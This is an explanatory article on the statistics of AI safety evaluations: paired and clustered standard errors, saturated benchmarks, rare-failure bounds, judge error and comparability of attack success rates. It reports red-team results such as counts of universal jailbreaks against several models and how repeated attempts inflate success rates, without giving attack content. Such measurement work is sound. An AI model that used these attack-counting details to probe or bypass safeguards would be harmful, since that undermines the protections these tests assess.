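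The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that only item-level results can test. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the gain in precision "free". Two generations from one developer probably fail on more of the same items than unrelated models do, though a change in safety training could move the failures to other items. Developers could settle the question by publishing b and c, or the correlation, next to the pass rates. Readers who have only the pass rates can only use the formula for separate items, which overstates the error whenever the correlation is positive.

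New's lead on four benchmarks out of five means little without these standard errors. Miller illustrates this with two fictitious models. One, Galleon, loses on two tests out of three, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and wins the third by 2.5. The margin of error is about 1.3 points for the win, which comes from 5,000 mathematics questions, and about 4.1 for the larger loss, which comes from 164 programming problems. After pairing, only the win is distinguishable from noise.

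### Items that come in families

All these formulas assume independent items. But items written from one template, or about one text, form a cluster, and a model that misreads the template tends to fail the whole cluster.

Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1 / n²) × the sum of (xᵢ − p)(xⱼ − p) over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster.

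If a model tends to pass or fail the items in a cluster together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

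When all clusters have m items, survey statisticians use a shortcut called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect and the standard error by its square root. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this kind of prediction against real results. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, ρ was about 0.74 for a small mathematics model. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 when the problems came from ten templates with ten problems each.

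An analyst who ignored the templates would not have noticed the difference, because the ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases. But that interval contained the score on the full pool in 99% of the draws from 100 templates and only 51% of the draws from ten. The textbook design effect predicted growth by a factor of 2.77, but the measured factor on held-out questions was 3.52. The 100 templates made up a large part of a small pool, which made their scores unusually stable. Correcting for the finite pool raised the prediction to 3.49.

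Clustering can also be mild. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents on tasks from twelve software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. Testers therefore have to measure ρ, which is hard to do on a benchmark with few clusters. With tasks from just two projects, intervals that Qiu built by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time instead of 95%. Using a ρ estimated from the results of earlier systems raised that figure to 94% or 95%. A developer testing New already has such results, at least for Old.

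In the worked example, suppose the 1,000 bias questions come from 20 templates with 50 variants each, and that ρ is 0.2 for the item-by-item changes between Old and New. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 93 independent ones. The paired margin of the composite rises from 0.010 to 0.013, so the gain of 0.012 is again within the margin. Whether this gain can be distinguished from zero therefore depends on ρ and r, neither of which appears in a table of pass rates.

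### The fixed benchmark and the wider universe of questions

The two measures that Keller and colleagues distinguish, benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions), have different standard errors because a score has two sources of random variation. Give each item i its own probability xᵢ that the model passes it. Items differ in xᵢ, and on any one run the model's response can go either way. If the tester collects K responses to each item, the variance of the average score is

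variance between items / n + average variance within items / (n × K).

Both terms count towards the error of generalized accuracy, but only the variation within items counts for benchmark accuracy.

Old's results on harmful requests have a total variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 per item. Suppose that 0.12 of this is between items and 0.04 within them. With one response per item, the standard error is √(0.16 / 400) = 0.020 for generalized accuracy and √(0.04 / 400) = 0.010 for benchmark accuracy. With ten responses per item, the standard error of benchmark accuracy falls to 0.003, but that of generalized accuracy only falls to about 0.018, because rerunning the same 400 requests does not reduce the error from variance between items. Reducing that error requires more requests.

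NIST reports that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but the scores had different variances. One task had word problems about small tables, and the other involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently from run to run than on the logic task, but their results varied more from question to question. The table score would therefore tend to change more than the logic score with new questions, and less with a rerun of the same questions.

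Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) for estimating generalized accuracy. In a simple version, the log-odds that a model passes an item equal the model's ability plus an effect for the item, and the item effects follow a bell curve. The analyst fits all models and items together, so every model's results help estimate how hard each item is. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the GLMM produced narrower intervals than plain averaging. It requires extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which the analyst can partly check against the data.

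The same fit also estimates each item's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned, which may mean that people and language models find different questions hard. All three benchmarks in the NIST study test capability or knowledge, so it is still unclear how well the method works on safety items, which many models hardly ever fail.

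Generalized accuracy is the right target for judging whether New is safer than Old, because users' requests will differ from the 400 in the test. Benchmark accuracy suits a narrower job, such as checking that an update has not broken behaviour on a fixed list of prompts that each matter to the developer.

### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent items roughly follows this curve. To test how many items are enough, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3 to 100 items with known true pass rates. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller benchmarks.

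Safety scores tend to fall near the ends of the range, where the approximation is weakest. The simulated pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas Old passes 98 of the 100 basic prompts. The usual interval for that score is 0.98 ± 0.027, which includes impossible pass rates above 1. If Old's true rate is 0.98, it will pass all 100 prompts in about 13% of draws. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that Old never fails. Across all possible draws, only about 87% of the intervals contain the true rate.

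Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 1 and has some width even for a perfect score. For Old's 98 passes out of 100, it runs from 0.930 to 0.994. The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, for which the analyst treats every pass rate as equally likely beforehand and updates on the results. After S passes in n items, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. Its central 95% for Old also runs from 0.930 to 0.994. New's 99 passes give a Wilson interval of 0.946 to 0.998, most of which overlaps with Old's.

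Paired and clustered comparisons had the same problem in the simulations. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends still gave intervals with too little coverage when there were few items, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had correct coverage at every size. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller relies on the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for thousands of items but decline to name a fixed cut-off. The normal approximation is fairly safe for the composite in the worked example, because more than half of the variance comes from harmful requests, where each model has dozens of failures. It is unreliable for the 100 basic prompts on their own.

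### How many items a comparison needs

A difference that falls inside its margin can mean that the models are equally safe or that the test was too small to tell. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference d must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Solving for the number of items gives

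n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where V is the variance of the difference on one item. For separate sets of items, V is the sum of the two models' p(1 − p). Pairing subtracts 2r times the product of their standard deviations.

Old scored 0.95 on the bias questions and New scored 0.96. With separate items for each model, V is 0.0475 + 0.0384 = 0.0859, and the developer needs about 6,700 items per model to detect a true difference of one point. With the same items for both models and a correlation of 0.5, V is 0.0432 and about 3,400 items are enough. With the 1,000 items the developer used, a paired test has 80% power to detect a difference of 1.8 points, so it would usually miss a true gain of one point.

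The composite detects gains somewhat more reliably because it pools five benchmarks. But if the true gain were 0.012 and the correlation 0.5, a test like this one would find the gain significant only about 63% of the time. The developer who found it significant was moderately lucky, and a repeat test of the same models with new items could easily miss it.

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many safety benchmarks are smaller. HarmBench, for example, has 400 items in HELM Safety. If two models each pass two thirds of these items and their results correlate at 0.5, the smallest detectable difference is about seven points with a paired analysis and about nine points without one.

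### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all current models pass nearly all of its items. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four harmful-request datasets in version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety were saturated. Under their strict pass rule, the mean pass rates on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94. The mean pass rate on HarmBench was 0.67, and it was the only one of the four datasets with enough variation left for their item-level analysis.

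A model that passes 94 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests fails six. Suppose its successor passes those six and still passes the other 94. If the two models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to pass any prompt on which their results differ, so the newer model would do better on all six with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is just significant at the usual 5% level. If the successor fixed only five failures, the probability would be 1 in 16, or about 6%, which is not significant. The successor therefore needs a perfect score to show a significant improvement, and if the older model already passes 95 or more prompts, its successor cannot show one on this test.

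Standard errors shrink as scores approach 1, so saturated benchmarks can look precise even when they produce too few failures to estimate the failure rate well. When failures are rare, the standard error of the failure rate, as a fraction of that rate, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. Old failed on 30 of 1,000 red-team dialogues, so the standard error is about 18% of its failure rate. It failed on only two of the basic prompts, so the standard error there is about 70% of the rate.

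This error carries over into a composite score. New leads on the basic prompts by a single item, but that item accounts for 0.002 of the composite's 0.012 gain, or one sixth. Stewart and colleagues add that a saturated dataset may still measure weaker models well, so the benchmark can stay useful for a developer's small models after it stops distinguishing between the large ones.

### Rare failures and clean results

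The most serious failures are often the rarest, and detecting a change in a rare failure takes a large test. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 items per model if each model gets different items, or about 1,200 if both get the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5. With different items, detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 per model. As a rule of thumb, the number of separate items per model needed to detect a halving is about 47 divided by the original failure rate.

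Often the newer model does not fail at all. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

A model with no failures on 100 prompts may still fail on up to 3% of similar ones, according to the statistical rule of three.

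Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs about whether a harm rate has halved or stayed the same. Kaur divides the probability of a clean result under the old rate by its probability under the halved rate. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07. The clean result makes the old rate about 14 times less plausible relative to the halved rate, which is strong evidence of improvement. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the reader learns almost nothing. If the old rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of the old rate against the halved one.

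Writing more prompts is therefore a slow way to learn about rare harms. Kaur argues that it helps more to use a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In an illustrative calculation, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

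The rule of three applies to a July 2026 result from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranked the safeguards of four models against misuse in areas such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

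With n = 1,500, the upper bound is 3 / 1,500, or 0.2%. If the attacks were independent, up to one in 500 further attacks of this kind might still be a universal jailbreak for either model. But the toolkit recombined the same techniques, so the attacks resemble the items in a clustered benchmark. If the 1,500 attacks carried as much information as 300 independent ones, the bound would be 1%. The bound also covers only attacks that unlock most of a domain, so an attack that worked on half of the requests would not have counted.

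Above all, the bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way. For the other two models, a bound from random attacks would have been badly wrong about expert-guided ones. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The 500 expert-guided attacks also don't represent those of a more skilled or better-funded attacker. FAR.AI writes that the clean result is "not a certificate of safety" and that it deliberately held some attacks back.

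A test can't show which of two model generations is safer if both have clean results. If the successor to Claude Fable 5 also withstands 1,500 such attacks without a universal jailbreak, its safeguards could be stronger, weaker or the same. A change from Grok 4.5 would be easier to measure, because 63 of 1,000 random attacks succeeded against it. If only 30 of 1,000 succeeded against its successor, the drop of 3.3 percentage points would exceed the margin of error of about 1.8 points, provided that the attacks were close to independent.

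## Error from repeated runs, judges and attack procedures

Running New on the same 2,950 items again would probably not produce a composite score of exactly 0.944, because the model's responses and the judge's verdicts both vary from run to run. In tests with deliberate attacks, the result also depends on how many attempts the tester makes and how the tester counts them.

### What changes when the items stay the same

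*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much temperature and random seed affect a language model's refusals. Temperature controls how often the model departs from the most likely next word, and the seed is the number that starts its random draws. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. A language model acting as judge labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs.

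Part of that figure comes from mixing temperatures and using three labels. When only the seed changed, labels flipped on an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1 across the four models. Over all 20 runs, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% if they counted as safe. The flips also cluster in doubtful cases. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and the 15 prompts about self-harm were the most stable.

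A flip rate of 19% moves the score by much less than 19 points, because flips in one direction largely offset flips in the other. At temperature 1, an average of 94.2% of a prompt's five responses had that prompt's most common label. The average run-to-run variance per prompt is at most the remaining 5.8%, or 0.058. If responses to different prompts vary independently, this variation adds a standard error of at most √(0.058 / 876) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 points, to a score over 876 prompts. Many of the differences between successive models are also smaller than one point.

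Responses still vary between runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Even when all five responses were identical, the judge gave them mixed labels on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen, so its consistency depended on which model it was grading. Larsen used no system prompt and tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the largest models could have quite different flip rates.

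Translating a prompt, an extreme form of rewording, can also change the verdict. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Each version of a prompt received one of four labels, and all 12 versions received the same label in only 12.8% of cases. This criterion is strict. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would get it for only about 12% of prompts. Still, a tester who used only one language would often have recorded a different verdict in another.

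The system prompt can have a larger effect than any of these, as it did in Anthropic's Siren test. Testers also have to keep reasoning effort constant, meaning how much reasoning a model does before it answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists reasoning effort, the rubric and the answer format among the things to hold constant when comparing prompt wordings. Otherwise, the variants may not measure the same thing.

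Testers control even less when they reach a model through an API, the interface to a developer's servers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of safety judges, left out proprietary models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice. If a tester scored Old a year ago and scores New today, the developer may have changed Old since then without renaming it, and a rerun may give a different score. Testing both models in the same week with recorded settings reduces this risk.

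### Splitting the variance into items, runs and judges

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats a score as a sum of effects from the model, the item, the judge, their combinations and the run. When two models face the same items and judges, anything that affects both equally cancels. With n items, m judges and K runs for each combination, the error variance left in one model's score is

V = σ²(model × item) / n + σ²(model × judge) / m + σ²(model × item × judge) / (n × m) + σ²(run) / (n × m × K).

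The variance of the difference between two models is twice this. The first term comes from items that are unusually hard for one of the models, and it shrinks only with more items. The second comes from judges that favour one model's style of answering. Adding items does not reduce it, so a tester needs more judges. The study used three runs because the last two terms cannot be separated with a single run.

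Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label on only 92.5% of prompts. That advice suits a tester who needs the right verdict on each prompt. For the average score, a tester who can afford a fixed number of responses does better to spend them on new items, since a new item reduces both the item term and the run term. Repeats are worthwhile when items are expensive. If a new item costs c times as much as another response, the best number of responses per item is

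K = √(c × run variance / item variance).

The earlier calculation assumed a run variance of 0.04 and an item variance of 0.12 for Old's harmful requests. With those variances, K is about 4 if an expert-written request costs 50 times as much as a response.

Repeated runs reduce the standard error more in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels the variation in difficulty that both models share but leaves the run noise. Suppose both models have a run variance of 0.04 on harmful requests. Run noise then makes up 27% of the variance of the difference when each model gets separate requests, and 54% when they share requests and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Collecting five responses per request instead of one lowers the standard error from 0.0271 to 0.0240 with separate requests and from 0.0192 to 0.0145 with shared ones.

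Judges can contribute more variance than reruns. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated the sources of score variance for five models on general answer quality, not safety. In all five, scores varied more between judges than between repeated responses. For the Gemini and Claude models, scores also varied slightly more between judges than between test scenarios. But some of the variance between judges comes from differences in how strict they are, which cancel out when comparing two models if the judge is equally strict with both.

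*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) used two language models to judge the same 15,822 responses on a Bengali safety benchmark. The overall attack success rate was 53.6% according to one judge and 50.0% according to the other, but the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.989 across the models tested. A tester who switched judges between Old and New could mistake the 3.6-point difference for progress. Using either judge for both would avoid most of this error.

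*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* separates random sources of variation, such as items, prompt wordings and repeats, from fixed choices, such as the temperature and the scoring method. A fixed choice shifts the score by the same amount however many responses the tester collects, so its effect does not average out. The tester can average over several choices or report how the result changes with each.

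In the worked example, the paired standard error of 0.0052 already includes the randomness of individual responses, because p(1 − p) covers both item and run variation. It leaves out shifts that affect many items at once, such as a judge that prefers New's style or a prompt template that suits Old. Suppose that these run-and-judge shifts have a standard deviation of 0.005 on the difference:

SE = √(0.0052² + 0.005²) = 0.0072.

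The margin of error rises from 0.010 to 0.014, so the gain of 0.012 is again not established. No number of additional items could reduce the margin below 1.96 × 0.005, or about 0.010.

### How judge error changes a failure rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the tester sees:

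observed failure rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, and suppose that the true failure rate falls from 4% to 2%:

Old: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.5%
New: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

The true failure rate halves, but the measured rate falls by only about a quarter. False alarms cause most of this distortion, because harmless responses are much more common than harmful ones. Only 38% of the responses that the judge flags for New are actually harmful, and a model that never failed would still show a failure rate of 3%.

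If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation for the true rate removes the bias:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model failure rates. In practice, the tester has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance. For a failure rate it is

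Var = [o(1 − o) / n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + t² × s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s − f)²,

where o is the observed rate over n responses, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. People have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of Old's responses and people label 200 harmless and 100 harmful ones for calibration. The corrected rate is 4%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If people had labelled all 1,000 responses without error, the standard error would have been 0.6 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on 200 harmless responses. Labelling 2,000 harmless responses would reduce the standard error to 1.0 point, but that is twice as many responses as the test contains, which would defeat the purpose of using an automatic judge.

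Calibrating the judge once and using the same error rates for both models saves work. The uncertainty in those rates then largely cancels in the comparison, provided the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose instead that New explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its harmless responses, compared with 3% of Old's. New's true failure rate of 2% is then measured as 6.7%, slightly above Old's 6.5%. Correcting both with Old's error rates gives 4.0% for Old and 4.3% for New, a slight increase even though the true failure rate halved.

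*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data, although on a knowledge test. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a sensitivity minus false-positive rate of 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

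Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. The variance grows with 1 / (s − f)², so the correction is nearly useless when the judge is poor. Another estimator, PPI++, relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is poor. It got the direction right but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and weakening the claim when the two values differ.

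A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look less safe than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The judge puts one system at 60% and the other at 46%, because it mostly raises false alarms on the first and mostly misses successful attacks on the second. The paper also cites a published case in which judges often misread a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

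### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement is a poor guide when failures are rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Three studies checked their safety judges against human labels: *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio models safer; *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that take sound and images; and a multilingual benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who audited 5% of the responses.

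| Study | Judge | Responses checked | Raw agreement | κ, judge and people | κ, people with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSteer | One language model | 500 | 90.8% | 0.81 | – |
| Omni-SafetyBench | Majority of five language models | 500 | 92.2% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| IndicSafe | GPT-4o | 3,000 | – | 0.64 | 0.67 |

In the last two studies, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. But a judge with agreement above 90% can still be too inaccurate to compare two fairly safe models. The SARSteer judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.14. At those rates, a true fall in harmful responses from 4% to 2% would appear as a fall from 17.1% to 15.4%. The judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on a benchmark where most responses are plain refusals,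 so this example may overstate the error there.

*SARSteer* argues that its measured safety gain is, if anything, too small, because its judge tends to raise false alarms. That follows only if the judge raises false alarms at the same rate with and without the safety method, and a method that changes how a model phrases its refusals could change that rate.

Two judges can also agree on most responses and still give quite different totals. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 responses from two of Larsen's models, but Llama labelled 87.0% of the responses as refusals and Claude 80.4%. If the pass rate is the share of refusals, switching judges changes it by 6.6 points, which is more than New's gain on any of its five benchmarks.

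Judges do much worse on responses to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used safety judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy depended on the model under test. On responses to unaltered requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model.

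The sample makes the judges look worse than they would on a full benchmark. The researchers had people label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, which excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But attack success rates count those flagged responses, so the finding still matters for published rates. The study also found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Adding judges, as the variance formula suggests, therefore helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

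How much judges agree also depends on the subject of the request. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same responses. The judges gave fairly similar safety verdicts on violence and other overt harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, and the other judges mostly disagreed. A new model generation that gives more financial advice could therefore look safer or less safe depending on the judge.

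Rare failures are the hardest to check. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a pilot with 54 outputs in which a language-model judge matched the author's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label. The judge matched none of the few labels that marked a safety risk. The pilot had only 18 different items, too few to give a reliable error rate, but it illustrates why a calibration set needs enough harmful responses to test sensitivity.

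### Wrong labels in the benchmark

Benchmarks themselves sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct or a harmless request as harmful. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for such errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judges and reward models (models that score responses during training), and several include safety items. The other three test science and mathematics.

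The audit relies on the fact that better models should do better on a sound item. Land and Bikel model the probability that a model gives the benchmark's answer as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its power to discriminate. The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model. They fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the second fits better, stronger models are moving away from the benchmark's answer, and the answer is probably wrong.

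This test flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that weren't debatable were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so these percentages measure agreement with a model, not with human experts. The 874 items cover all subjects, so they don't show how many safety labels are wrong.

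The method is weakest on saturated safety tests. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, a large share of them from safety subsets. Answers to these items don't vary with model ability, so the fit can't show whether the items' labels are right.

Reading the prompts can reveal errors that such a fit would miss. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which an earlier study had reported high attack success rates. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A more helpful successor would answer more of these prompts and therefore appear less safe.

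If a share e of pass-fail labels is wrong at random, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% wrong labels, a true gain of 4 points appears as 3.6, and a perfect model scores 95%. On a saturated benchmark, the effect of wrong labels can be larger than the gain. New leads by one item on the 100 basic prompts, so one wrong label could account for the whole lead.

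### When attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates are comparable only if each test allows the same number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a rate of 2% per attempt becomes 26% over 15 attempts. If a developer reported 4% for Old from single attempts and 26% for New from 15, New would look more than six times as vulnerable, even though each attempt on it was half as likely to succeed.

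*Comparison requires valid measurement* found the same mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% figure from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. The gap between the published figures is therefore weak evidence of which method is stronger.

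The formula cannot reliably convert between single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that 4% of requests always succeed against Old and the rest never do. The success rate against Old is then 4% after one attempt and still 4% after 15. If every request has a 2% chance of succeeding against New on each attempt, the rate is 2% after one attempt and 26% after 15. New is safer against someone who tries once and much less safe against someone who tries 15 times, so the tester has to decide which of these people the score is about.

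Judge errors also build up over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it would report at least one success in 15 attempts for 37% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for these errors. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

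The attacks can also favour one model, because testers often develop them against a particular model. If testers develop attacks on Old and then replay them on New, the attacks are fitted only to Old's weaknesses. A lower attack success rate on New would then reflect its resistance to attacks developed on Old, and an attacker who worked on New directly might succeed as often as on Old.

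## How weights and scales decide what counts as progress

Even if every pass rate in the worked example were exact, New could score above or below Old depending on the weights. Equal weights put New 0.012 ahead. Suppose the developer instead gives over-refusal a weight of w and splits the rest equally among the other four benchmarks, on which New gained 0.0175 on average. The change in the composite is then

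0.0175 × (1 − w) − 0.01 × w,

which turns negative once w exceeds about 0.64. Few people would weight over-refusal that heavily. But the weights in the formula are only part of the choice, because the spread of the scores and the scale they are on also affect how much each benchmark counts.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

If every model had the same score on a benchmark, that benchmark would raise all their composites equally and have no effect on the comparison, whatever its weight. A benchmark's influence therefore depends on how far the models differ on it. For two models, its share of the gap is

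share = weight × difference on the benchmark / difference on the composite.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published HELM Safety scores for six models. It had retrieved the scores on 3 November 2025 from version 1.16.0 of the leaderboard.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 | Effective weight |
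|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82.2% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 8.7% |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 4.6% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4.0% |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.5% |
| Plain mean | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.838 | |

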